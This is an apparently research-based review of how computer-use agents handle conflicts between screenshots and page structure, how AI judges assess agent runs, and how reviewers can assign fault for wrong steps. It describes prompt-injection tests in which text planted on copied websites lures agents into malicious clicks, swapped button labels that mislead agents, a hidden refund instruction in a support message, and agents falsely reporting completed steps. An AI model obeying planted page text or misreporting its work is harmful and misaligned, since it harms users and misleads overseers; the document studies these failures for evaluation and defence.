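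Giving a model the image before the text may work better than instructing it to prioritize the image. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) paired 499 strange images with false text describing something more ordinary. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% when it received both together, even with an instruction to prioritize the image. A more forceful instruction raised the score to 50.5%. The score reached 84.2% when the model first described the image without seeing the text, then compared its description with the text.

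On the order page, the equivalent would be to have the model read the total from the screenshot before it receives the tree. But the effect varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 52.3% to 79.9% with the two-step method, while Qwen3-Instruct fell from 77.8% to 68.0%. GPT-5.1's scores also depended on the source of the false text. With text from a different AI model, it scored 68% on a sample of 100 images without any special method. Many models also did badly on these images without any text, so the false text doesn't fully explain the low scores.

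Some builders give text authority over the screen. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) prompts an agent to "absolutely trust" a text account of what changed on the screen if it conflicts with the screenshots. That text isn't page structure, but the rule shows why a reviewer needs to see the agent's instructions, because under the input standard a model that follows such a rule has done what it was told. By contrast, *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, uses screenshots as its main input and keeps accessibility trees for debugging and comparisons, because the trees' coverage and accuracy differ between operating systems.

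### Checking before the click

If an instruction isn't enough, the software can check the click itself. Of Zhang and colleagues' two safeguards, the certificate check refuses a click on the wrong target, while the consistency gate searches for the right one. On the web tasks with swapped text, the four open-weight models had these results:

| Safeguard | Clicked the element the structure pointed to | Refused | Error rate | Extra model queries per action |
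|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 0% | 96–100% | 0 |
| Instruction to trust the screen | 92–97% | 0% | 95–100% | 0 |
| Certificate check | 22–38% | 59–77% | 96–100% | 1 |
| Consistency gate | 28–43% | 0% | 56–75% | 1.8–2.0 |

The consistency gate completed more tasks than the certificate check but clicked the wrong element slightly more often. When the structure contained a stale element, the certificate check stopped every click on it, while the gate let through 3 to 7%. The certificate check looks useless if refusals are counted as errors. It may still be the better choice for purchases, because failing to place an order is usually easier to fix than placing one by mistake.

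Both safeguards worked less well on phone screens, which have more elements close together. On phones, the gate needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries per action and still left an error rate of 68 to 94%. The certificate check also refused some correct clicks. When there was no conflict, it raised the error rate to between 6 and 10% on the web tasks and to as much as 48% on the phone tasks. An agent that refused nearly half of its correct clicks would be very annoying to use, so a builder might run the check only before payments and other steps that are hard to undo.

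Extra queries also take time, and the page can change again while the model is answering them. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that browsers give outside software no standard way to freeze a page while an agent decides what to do. A check that finds the right total could therefore be out of date by the time the click arrives. A safeguard that only confirms that the target is a "Place order" button will also approve the £48 order, so it has to check the total as well.

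Some newer tools leave more of the checking to the model. According to *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), CUA Driver returns both the accessibility tree and a screenshot by default, so the model can use the pixels if the tree is wrong. The paper's own tool lets the model request a screenshot when the tree doesn't contain enough information. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a weakness in both designs, because models that had both sources often used the wrong one, and a stale total of £38 gives a model no obvious reason to request a screenshot. The agent in *Probe to Act* (2026) matches DOM elements to the pixels as it goes and can verify a candidate before acting, which is closer to the consistency gate.

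### Newer models and the limits of the evidence

Zhang and colleagues name several limits of their study. The open-weight models are small, with 7 to 30 billion parameters. The larger commercial models all came from OpenAI. The researchers ran them only on an early set of 310 cases, in June 2026, so there are no results for them on the stale text from live websites. AI models did some of the labelling for the cases added later, although people checked all the ghost elements.

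The closest tests of newer models use charts and arithmetic problems, not web pages. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave models a chart and a written report that supported different answers, then made one or the other harder to read. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, like most of the smaller models, changed their answers more when the chart became harder to read than when the report did. When the conflict was between two arithmetic problems, one in text and one in an image, GPT-5.6-Luna was affected more by damage to the text than to the image. They conclude that models have no fixed preference for text or images. It would therefore be risky to assume that a newer model treats an order page the way gpt-5.4 treated web text in June.

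Tests of complete tasks also suggest that hybrid agents use the screenshot. In *StressWeb*, eight models received both a screenshot and the DOM. The performance of all eight dropped more when the researchers distorted the page's appearance than when they added clutter and decoy elements to the DOM. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, passed 55.0% of the checkpoints on clean pages, 41.6% on visually distorted ones and 51.5% with a cluttered DOM. But the clutter didn't usually replace a correct value with a believable wrong one, which is where Zhang and colleagues found the most trouble.

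Giving an agent both sources can lower its score even when nobody has tampered with either. *EngiWorld* (2026) tested agents on 100 tasks in professional engineering software, with screenshots alone and then with an accessibility tree as well. Adding the tree raised Kimi K3's score, lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's and barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's, which went from 29.8 to 29.1. A builder who adds page structure as a backup for the screenshot would need to test whether it helps the particular model, including in cases where the two disagree.

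## Tests of agents that receive only one of the two

An agent that receives only the screenshot or only the page structure can't pick the wrong source in a conflict. But its one source may lack a fact it needs, or contain a false one with nothing to contradict it. Test designers have deliberately built pages that create these problems. A wrong answer on such a page may come from the model or from the agent builder's choice of input, and judging it by the perceptual standard can then give a different result from judging it by the input standard.

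### Facts that only one version contains

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) presents 375 tasks that test whether web agents both finish their work and follow rules. The current version includes 80 tasks called the Modality Challenge, set in SuiteCRM, an open-source program for keeping customer records. In the 40 Vision-Advantage tasks, the answer appears on the screen but not in the accessibility tree, and in the 40 DOM-Advantage tasks, it is in the page structure but not in the screenshot.

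These are the worked examples:

| What the agent has to find | In the first screenshot | In the accessibility tree | Available to a sighted person |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many of 12 contact rows have a certain background colour | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which contact is leftmost after a style rule turns the rows sideways | Yes | Only the original order | Yes |
| Third-quarter revenue on a chart painted on a canvas | Yes | No | Yes |
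| The name in row 45 of a 50-row table | No | Yes | After scrolling |
| A contact's priority, held in a hidden attribute | No | Reportedly | Not without developer tools |

In the chart task, a script paints four bars above the list of contacts, for $80,000, $95,000, $105,000 and $105,000. The agent has to report revenue for the third quarter. A screenshot-only agent can read $105,000 from the picture, while an agent with only the accessibility tree receives the same list of contacts as before and no sign of a chart. (The third and fourth quarters have the same value, so a model that reads the wrong bar can still get the right answer.)

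The instruction tells the agent that the page has a new chart, so a structure-based agent that can't find one has good reason to think its input is incomplete. Under the input standard, a reviewer couldn't fault the agent for not knowing the figure, but could fault it for making one up.

The sideways table gives a structure-based agent less warning, since the only clue is that the question is about position. The tree still lists the contacts in their original order, so the agent could easily answer with the first name listed, which may not be the leftmost on the screen.

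Levy and colleagues describe the vision tasks as unsolvable for "DOM-only" agents, but their explanation is about the accessibility tree. An agent that receives the full DOM, with its styles and scripts, might find a row's background colour or the numbers that the script uses to draw the chart, depending on how much of that text the builder's software keeps. A reviewer therefore needs to know which form of page structure the agent received.

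For the DOM-Advantage task about row 45, a script adds a table of 50 names to the page. The first screenshot shows roughly the first 33 rows, but the tree contains all 50, so a structure-based agent can answer in one step. Levy and colleagues call each task unsolvable with the other input, but they also explain that a vision-only agent can scroll down and look again, which would let it see the missing name.

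Both standards would therefore fault a screenshot-only agent that could scroll but guessed the name instead. A person would scroll to row 45, and the agent could have done the same. Page structure doesn't always have the advantage here. Anthropic's browser tool leaves out off-screen elements by default, so an agent using it might also have to request row 45.

In the hidden-attribute task, by contrast, scrolling doesn't help. The screen shows only each contact's name and email address. Each contact also has a priority and an internal ID, stored in data attributes, which developers use to attach information to an element for their own scripts. According to Levy and colleagues, the accessibility tree includes these attributes. Browsers don't normally copy data attributes into that tree, so it would be worth checking the logged input before blaming a structure-based agent for missing them.

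Under the perceptual standard, a screenshot-only agent does nothing wrong by reporting that it can't find the priority, since its user couldn't find it on the page either. A structure-based agent that gives the right priority passes the test, but the user can't check the answer by looking. Other DOM-Advantage tasks use text meant only for screen readers, so a blind user could check the answer but a sighted user couldn't.

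### What a score on these tasks measures

Levy and colleagues tested three public agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Agent Workflow Memory completed 34% of the 375 tasks, WorkArena-Legacy 26% and WebVoyager 12.8%. They completed 20%, 15% and 10.3% of the tasks, respectively, without breaking a rule.

The researchers don't report separate scores for the Modality Challenge, and the overall scores can't replace them. An agent that couldn't do any of the 40 tasks of one type because of its input would lose at most 10.7 percentage points overall, and many other weaknesses could cause a loss of that size. The challenge is therefore more useful as a test design than as evidence about these agents.

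The researchers intend people to compare an agent's scores on the two types of task to measure how much each kind of input contributes. But the questions differ, and counting coloured rows may be harder than copying a name from a table, even for a model that has both the screenshot and the tree. Giving one model the same 40 tasks several times, changing only its input, would be more informative.

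Suppose a model solves none of the 40 vision tasks with the tree alone and 30 of them once it also has the screenshot. The 30 extra successes come from the builder's decision to include the screenshot. The ten remaining failures are better evidence about the model, though some could be due to shrunken images. With only the tree, all 40 failures would have looked the same in the results.

When the answer was never in the input, a failed task reflects the builder's choice of input at least as much as the model. The perceptual standard still counts it as a failure because a person could have read the chart, which is useful to someone deciding whether to buy the product. The input standard doesn't count it against the model unless the model ignored a warning, passed up a chance to get the missing information or invented an answer.

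The benchmark's main score doesn't capture that last distinction. It works like this for each task:

score = task completed (1 or 0) × no rules broken (1 or 0)

An agent that can't complete the task scores zero whatever else it does, so one that reports finding no chart gets the same score as one that makes up a revenue figure. A separate measure, the Risk Ratio, divides the number of violations by the number of rules. The two agents' Risk Ratios could differ if the invented figure counted as a violation.

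The Modality Challenge tasks have an average of two rules each from the category on fabricated information. None has a rule from the category on reporting errors openly, even though the researchers argue elsewhere that a good benchmark should let agents answer "I don't know". A reviewer applying the input standard would have to read the agents' answers as well as count the correct ones.

### The misnamed Save and Cancel buttons

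A page can also give an agent false information. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes a test in which Merj, a web consultancy, gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels and asked agents to save a document. One agent clicked "Cancel" first in all 25 of its runs.

A false accessible name can have this effect because agents use the accessibility tree to identify the elements they can interact with, as Google's *Accessibility for agents* explains.

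The verdict on those 25 clicks depends on what the agent received. Suppose the labels were swapped, so that the button a person saw as "Cancel" had the accessible name "Save":

- A structure-based agent would have received a button named "Save" and clicked it, as the user asked. Every click would be a mistake by the perceptual standard and reasonable by the input standard.
- A hybrid agent would also have had the visible words in its screenshot. It would fail by both standards if the words were legible, because it had evidence against the label and acted without resolving the conflict.
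- A screenshot-only agent would never have received the false names, so the labels couldn't explain its clicks. It must have misread the buttons or misunderstood the task.

There would be 25 wrong clicks in each case. That count measures the reliability of the whole product on that page, and it is evidence about the model only when combined with a record of the input.

The open-weight models Zhang and colleagues tested rarely followed mismatched labels, but those models also had the screenshot, and Merj chose its labels to mislead. How an agent specifies its clicks could also matter, since models that answer with coordinates tend to resist false text.

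If the runs were independent, 25 failures out of 25 would suggest that this agent clicks "Cancel" first at least 89% of the time on that page. They are much weaker evidence of how common the failure is on other pages with other labels. The result may also be one of the more striking ones, since Merj built 100 tests and then tried several models on live pages, and Zecchini mentions this result near the start of the article.

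The result applies to the version Merj tested and may also be out of date. Merj began the research in November 2025, and Zecchini cautions that an agent may now pass a test it failed in December, while a new model may fail in a different way.

Merj also has a commercial interest. It sells services to companies with websites, and the article promotes Merj's method, Agent Interaction Monitoring. One of Zecchini's main conclusions is that only measurements on a company's own site, not public benchmarks, can show whether agents can complete important tasks there. The conclusion may be right, but it is also a reason to hire a firm like Merj. Anyone with a test page could check whether swapped labels mislead a given agent. The article's broader claim, that a large share of agent failures comes from defects that accessibility work already addresses, is harder to check because it depends on which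 pages Merj tested and how it classified the failures.

Merj's method does record whether the change the user wanted happened, which a count of wrong clicks leaves out. Clicking "Cancel" first is less serious if the agent notices and then saves the document. Suppose a structure-based agent clicks the misnamed button and the next page reads "Changes discarded". Under the input standard, the click is excusable, but telling the user that the document was saved is not, because by then the model had received the correction.

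On a real site, the misnamed button would also fail WCAG's label rule, so the site would share responsibility for the click.

### When the test designer chooses the input

Benchmark designers, like builders, have to choose which inputs agents receive. *OS-Omni* supports agents that receive screenshots, accessibility trees or both, but its main experiments use screenshots alone. It gives two practical reasons: screenshots are available on all six of its platforms, and they make the agents' inputs more uniform.

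Using screenshots makes it easier to compare agents with people, who also see the screen, although the team doesn't argue for screenshots on that basis. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, completed 68.5% of the tasks on average, compared with 77.3% for people. If the agents had worked from accessibility trees, some of that gap could have come from information that people had and the agents didn't. Screenshots reduce this problem, although a person also sees what happens between one screenshot and the next.

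Giving the models only screenshots also makes it harder to explain why their results differ between operating systems. The three leading models beat people on Linux, but the best results on macOS and iOS were 54.2% and 41.7%, more than 25 points below the human scores. The models may be worse at operating Apple's software, or they may need information that a screenshot doesn't make clear. Running the same tasks with the accessibility tree added, where it is available and complete, would help separate these explanations.

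Twelve of the 300 tasks use both a computer and an Android phone, whose screen appears in a window on the computer's desktop. A person or a screenshot-only agent can see the phone's buttons there. The desktop's accessibility tree would probably contain the window but not the buttons. If so, an agent with only that tree would fail for the same reason as in the chart task.

*OS-Omni* also judges success by what the software has stored at the end, not by the last screenshot. The team points out that a document can look finished while the exported file is wrong, so an agent could fail even though its final screenshot shows no error. Failing the agent is fair by either standard if it could have opened the file and found the problem, since a careful person exporting a document would probably check it. It is less fair if the error appears only in data that no screen displays.

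Sometimes the choice of input seems to make little difference. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used copies of six popular websites, including Amazon and Gmail, to test whether text planted on a page could persuade an agent to click a malicious button or link. The researchers tried giving agents the screenshot, the accessibility tree and the full HTML, separately and in combination, and noticed "very small differences" in how often the agents completed ordinary tasks or fell for an attack. They then used the accessibility tree alone, because it was cheap and worked with the most models.

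This doesn't contradict the Modality Challenge, because the planted text was in places such as calendar events and posts, where it would normally appear both on the screen and in the page structure. The choice of input would probably have mattered more if the instructions had been invisible on the screen or inside an image. Korgul and colleagues built their software to support attacks through images, but didn't test any in the study. The study also had only 18 ordinary tasks, so one task changes a model's completion rate by almost six percentage points, which makes modest differences between inputs hard to detect.

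In the main experiment, the six models clicked the planted button or link in 25% of the tests on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. They clicked planted buttons more than three times as often as planted links. The buttons' size or colour can't explain the difference, because the models received only the accessibility tree.

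## Whether judges of agent runs reach different verdicts from different records

Most agent runs have no planted button whose clicks a program can count, so a person or another AI model has to read the record afterwards and decide whether the agent did what the user asked. Researchers call such a model a judge or verifier. The record can include screenshots, page structure, the agent's actions and its written reasoning. If the record differs from what the agent received, the judge may apply a standard that nobody chose.

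### The same runs judged from the tree and from the screenshot

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI judges agree with experts. It includes 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, across five sets of web tasks. Six researchers who study web agents labelled the runs for success, unwanted side effects and repetitive loops. They worked from the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning, and could open the accessibility tree when the screenshots weren't enough. A second person also labelled some of the runs, and the two success labels matched 89.3% of the time.

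None of the 12 AI judges reached 70% precision, meaning that for each judge, the experts had marked more than 30% of the runs it passed as failures. Four models judged the runs twice, once with the final accessibility tree and once with the final screenshot. Both times, they also had the agent's actions and reasoning. Recall is the share of the runs passed by the experts that the judge also passed.

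| Judge model | Precision with tree | Precision with screenshot | Recall with tree | Recall with screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 69.4% | 81.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 68.1% | 83.1% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 64.5% | 86.1% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 64.5% | 89.8% | 86.1% |

Changing the record moved precision by at most three points, and not always in the same direction. All four models had higher recall with the tree and also passed more runs overall.

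These small differences don't show that the tree and the screenshot contained the same information. GPT-4o mini's precision was 60.7% with neither of them and 62.1% with both, which was lower than with the screenshot alone. The judge apparently based most of its verdict on the agent's own account, so the version of the page it was given made little difference.

The typical errors fit this explanation. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had the right one, and a judge without the screenshot accepted this claim. Another judge passed a run in which the agent claimed to have applied a filter after several failed attempts. Judges with screenshots also made such mistakes. In one run, the travel time the user wanted was on the screen, but the agent reported that the task was impossible. The judge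 noticed the travel time and passed the run anyway.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, made a similar comparison with a newer verifier, which searches a recorded run for evidence on each requirement of the task. They tested it on WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites:

| Record | Accuracy | Runs it could settle from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 80.0% | 33% |
| Screenshots and trees | 80.0% | 75% |
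| Trees | 76.7% | 85% |

When the verifier couldn't settle a run, it fell back on a quick initial judgement. The page-structure trees let it settle many more runs, but it was less accurate without the screenshots. Three other judges started with both sources, and removing the screenshots changed their accuracy by two points or less.

A judge's total accuracy can stay nearly the same while its individual verdicts change. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *OSReward* that changing which screenshots a judge received moved its accuracy by less than half a point but reversed 5 to 7% of its verdicts. Rerunning a judge on an identical record, with some randomness in its answers, reversed 6 to 9%. A researcher would therefore have to run the judge several times on each version of the record to find out whether the record changed a verdict.

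In one *VeriCUA* example, the final screenshot showed cheap shoes, as the user wanted, so a judge with only that screenshot would have had little reason to fail the run. In the tree, the page appeared as a keyword search instead of the shop's category page, and some prices were above the user's limit, though the tree may have included products further down the page.

### What newer judges achieve

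*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebJudge, a judge for Online-Mind2Web, the paper's set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. WebJudge lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and decides from those and the action history. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini, it agreed with human labels 85.7% of the time. On the *AgentRewardBench* runs, its precision was 82.0%, well above that of the earlier judges. But its recall was only 47.8%, so it failed more than half of the runs the experts had passed.

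A newer model doesn't necessarily improve this kind of judge. In *StructAgent* (2026), a similar judge running on Qwen3.5-27B agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs, or 86%. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports higher agreement, averaging 97.0% across three agents, for a judge that also reads the requests a page sends. The requests can show that a filter took effect when the screenshot is ambiguous. WebJudge scored 87.0% on the same agents, but it used o4-mini while the new judge used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model may account for some of the improvement.

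Difficult runs are still a problem for judges. Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 human-labeled runs, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. On 284 hard runs, mostly ones that had divided the annotators, it was right 69.7% of the time, which a judge could match by failing every run. Across all the judges, two-thirds of the errors came from passing an incomplete task.

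The agent's own text again strongly influenced the verdicts. When the researchers removed the agent's reasoning and actions from the record, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of the verdicts changed. A judge might therefore pass the £48 order because the agent wrote "the total is £38, within the limit", even if the screenshot showed £48. For a structure-based agent, this would match the verdict under the input standard, but only by luck, because the judge could just as easily accept a £38 total that the agent had made up.

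### How a record brings in a standard

Xue and colleagues left accessibility trees out of WebJudge because some agents, such as Operator, don't provide them, some websites don't support them, and the extra text adds time and cost. Leaving them out does little harm when the agent uses only screenshots, because the judge has roughly the same view of the page as the agent.

But Xue and colleagues also used WebJudge on the *AgentRewardBench* runs, some of which came from an agent that was built on Llama 3.3, a text-only model, and never received a screenshot. If that agent had placed the £48 order because its tree showed £38, the screenshots given to WebJudge would have seemed to show it ignoring a clear limit. Failing the run for that reason would judge a text-only agent by the perceptual standard, although nobody had decided that this was right.

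Human labels don't solve the problem, because the experts also worked mainly from screenshots. They could check the tree when a screenshot was insufficient, but a clearly legible £48 gives no sign that anything is missing. A person and an AI judge looking at the same pictures could agree on every run and both overlook what the agent had received. High agreement with human labels is therefore not evidence that the judge is using the right standard. (Zhang and colleagues similarly relied on annotators who saw only pixels.)

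A screenshot-based verdict can still be right about the outcome, since the user did pay too much. But if developers use that verdict to train the model, which is one of the main uses Lù and colleagues have in mind for judges, training could penalise a sensible choice and leave the slow page capture unchanged.

A judge that reads only the tree has the opposite problem. If the snapshot still shows £38, the judge may pass an order that the user has good reason to complain about. If a screenshot-only agent correctly reads $105,000 from a chart drawn in a canvas element, the judge has no evidence for the figure and may conclude that the agent invented it.

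The judge's tree may also differ from the agent's. The *VeriCUA* software cuts element names to 110 characters and returns at most 150 lines at a time. *AJ-Bench* (2026) warns its judge that the tree may be incomplete and recommends looking for missing content instead of guessing. This is good advice for judging the outcome, but the judge might then find a delivery charge that was not in the agent's input and penalize the agent for missing it.

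Even WebJudge's record includes some text from the page structure, because the action history for some agents identifies elements by their aria-labels. With the misnamed buttons, the judge could receive a click on "Save" together with a screenshot of a button marked "Cancel". SeeAct and Agent-E also capture an extended full-page screenshot, while Browser Use captures only the visible part, so a delivery charge below the edge of the window could be in the judge's record for one agent and missing for another on the same page.

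A rule about which evidence takes priority helps only if it is specific. *LocalLSTC* (2026) required annotators to follow the execution record whenever evidence from an evaluator conflicted with it. But a hybrid agent's record of the order page would contain both £38 and £48, so the rule wouldn't settle which total counted.

### Failures the agent could have avoided

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, separate what an agent could control from what it couldn't. Their Universal Verifier gives each run two marks. The outcome mark is a pass or fail, based on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process mark measures how well the agent carried out each part of the task:

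process score = points earned ÷ points available

The formula includes only criteria that apply to the run. Agents lose process points for choosing the wrong product, reasoning badly, inventing facts or giving up too soon, but not for login walls or sold-out items. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

The outcome mark is close to the perceptual standard because it is given from the user's point of view, and the process mark is closer to the input standard. But the list of uncontrollable factors covers website problems and product availability, and leaves out information that the agent's own software failed to pass on. The verifier also gives screenshots more weight than the agent's claims. If a structure-based agent correctly reported the £38 in its tree, the verifier could treat the figure as invented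 because the screenshot showed £48. A new category for missing or outdated input would help only if the verifier also received that input.

On 140 runs that the team's own annotators had labelled, the Universal Verifier passed 1% of the failed runs, compared with 22% for WebJudge, but it also failed 32% of the successful ones. Rosset and colleagues then had outside annotators label another 106 runs. The annotators' agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.53 to 0.57 on outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 on process. Reviewers applying the input standard should expect similar disagreement, since they too have to judge how well the agent acted.

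After the annotators read the verifier's reasoning, they reversed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers say the verifier had found failures the annotators missed, though some annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation. Verdicts also depend on the guidelines. When the researchers re-examined 30 runs that the *AgentRewardBench* experts had passed, they found that they would have failed eight under their own rules.

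Other researchers separate out environment or software failures before assessing the agent. Sun, Cheng and colleagues discarded runs with persistent blocks, network failures or frozen pages before anyone labelled them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting agents' errors separately from runs that the surrounding software ended. In one part of a benchmark, that software rather than an agent produced the final answer in almost half of the runs.

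The same study found that 72% of failed runs contained earlier evidence contradicting the error, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. When several agents share a task, the evidence may have reached a different agent from the one that made the mistake, so the one at fault did not necessarily ignore it. To apply the input standard, a reviewer would need a separate record of what each model received.

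### People checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 participants, of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a browser agent that shows users its steps and screenshots. In the first study, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the log, the cart held three items, and the participant believed this although the browser showed only two.

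In the second study, participants checked finished tasks using different summaries. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A reviewer using the input standard could make the same mistake by finding each step reasonable and assuming that the result was right.

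The researchers also changed the record that participants saw. If the agent had cited text without scrolling to it, or had taken a screenshot before the page loaded, they manually captured a new screenshot of the information. The new screenshots made the answers easier to check, but they showed participants content that was missing from the agent's own screenshots.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve (0.18). When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With only 12 participants, these effect sizes are uncertain. Still, a reviewer's confidence seems to be a poor guide to whether they judged a disputed step correctly.

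### The missing comparison

None of these studies had judges assess the same disputed step under both standards. The two that compared trees with screenshots measured verdicts on whole runs and didn't report separate results for runs in which the tree and screenshot conflicted. Rosset and colleagues separated process from outcome, but didn't test whether verdicts changed when the judge received the agent's actual input. It is therefore unknown how often changing the standard would reverse a finding of fault.

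An experiment could measure this with runs like the £48 order, from all three kinds of agent. Some judges would get the screenshots, others the logged input, and others both. Within each group, half would decide whether a reasonable viewer would have placed the order, and the other half whether the order was reasonable given what the model received. This would separate the effect of the record judges see from the effect of the standard they apply. It would also show how many judges with only screenshots say they can't tell what the model received, and how many give a verdict anyway.

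## Assigning fault for a wrong step

Until someone runs that experiment, a reviewer can at least settle the facts in a fixed order before deciding who was at fault, to avoid adopting a standard by accident. Research on agent failures and accident investigation supports the parts of the review below, but no single source sets out the whole review, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Establish the true state of the page when the agent acted.
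2. Recover the exact input the model had received by then.
3. Check whether the correct value was in that input.
4. Decide what a reasonable viewer would have seen.
5. Run the step again with one version corrected, and see whether the agent acts differently.

### Reconstructing what the operator knew

Accident investigators know how events ended, which the people involved could not know when they acted. *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) relies on the local rationality principle that people do what is reasonable given their limited knowledge, goals and resources at the time. An investigator should therefore ask why an action made sense to the person who took it.

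One of Dekker's examples is an airliner that turned towards the mountains and crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Boeing, which made the aircraft, later listed the instruments that would have shown the turn, including a map display "if selected". Dekker objects that this shows only that the data was physically available, not what the pilots could have observed while busy with other tasks.

After a bad purchase, a logged screenshot can mislead a reviewer into thinking the agent saw everything in it. If the £48 on the order page appeared only in the screenshot, a structure-based agent never received that figure. A hybrid agent did, so the reviewer has to find out why the model didn't use it.

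Dekker recommends describing events in the plain terms of the job first and adding psychological concepts only at the end. For the order page, a reviewer would write that the model received a tree with a total of £38 and, two seconds later, a screenshot with a total of £48. The reviewer would save words like "hallucinated" or "ignored" for later, because using them assumes an answer about what went wrong.

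The comparison with pilots is limited because Dekker assumes that people come to work intending to do a good job, and he wants to prevent accidents rather than allocate blame. A model can fail for no sensible reason, and a user who wants a refund needs someone to be responsible. The principle is a good reason to reconstruct the agent's input, but not to presume that the agent acted well.

### Recovering what the model received

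The agent's log may be wrong about the state of the page, so the reviewer needs other evidence, such as the shop's records or a timestamped copy of the page. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers also keep details of the tools an agent used, such as the contents of a shopping cart before, during and after the interaction.

They think reconstructing an incident requires the model's complete input, and they want separate logs for each part of the agent's software. In one of their examples, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages in the terminal. A reviewer who had only the agent's outputs might mistake this for carelessness.

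In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the inputs matter for assigning fault. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step. An AI investigator found the decisive step 30% of the time with the full record and 19% of the time without the inputs. Its accuracy in naming the responsible component fell from 66% to 56%.

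The researchers also looked at 184 failures from an earlier collection, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which recorded only the agents' outputs. In at least 21% of them, a developer couldn't reliably tell what had gone wrong. None of this work was about conflicts between screenshots and page structure, but these would probably be even harder to diagnose from outputs, since an agent that relies on a £38 price and one that ignores a £48 price both place the order with the same click.

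The input can also disappear. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that manipulated content may exist only briefly, before or during a run. The same is true of a total that a script later replaces. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers had agreements that it would store nothing. By the time a user notices the £48 on a monthly card statement, the input may be gone unless the agent's builder kept its own copy.

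A useful log also records where each item came from. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) sorts the contents of test logs by whether the benchmark, the surrounding software or the model produced them. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, recommends separate entries for the user's instruction, the system's own inferences, whatever the merchant showed and the agent's final acceptance. On the order page, those entries would be the user's £40 limit, the system's inferred total of £38, the merchant's displayed total of £48 and the completed order, which together make the conflict obvious.

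When checking whether the input contained the correct value, a reviewer who has already seen the £48 may find it hard to judge the rest of the input fairly. One precaution is to ask a colleague what they would have done with the same input, without showing them the screenshot unless the model received it. Another colleague can then judge the rendered page without seeing the tree.

The agent's written reasoning may help assign fault, for example if it contains "the total is £38, within the limit". But Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

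### Running the step again

Even a complete log shows only that the old total and the order occurred together. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in the agent's history should test the claim by restoring the agent to the moment before it acted, changing only the information in question, and letting it continue.

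Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents a tool for this kind of test. It can replace one observation, such as the total on a page, and run the agent forward many times, since a model may respond differently to the same input. For the order page, the calculation would be:

effect of the old total = share of reruns that order with the original input − share that order with the corrected input

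The reviewer should change only one version per rerun, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments.

Dekker is wary of counterfactuals because saying that a crew could have avoided a crash doesn't explain why they acted as they did, and it encourages hindsight bias. A reviewer can partly answer this objection by giving the model the same input again, which tests the explanation in a way that isn't possible with a pilot who remembers the accident. But a rerun can't show whether anyone had a duty to supply the correct total.

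It can also help find the decision that mattered, which often comes before the harmful action. In Shah's example, a customer sends a support agent a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and then calls the refund tool, so blaming the call would miss the earlier decision. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that later steps can also look worse because they inherit an earlier mistake.

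Rerunning from an early step gives every later step another chance to turn out differently, so an unimportant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step from which rerunning still changes the outcome. On the order page, that might be the step where the model writes that the total is within the limit, if the click follows almost automatically. Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases with known causes.

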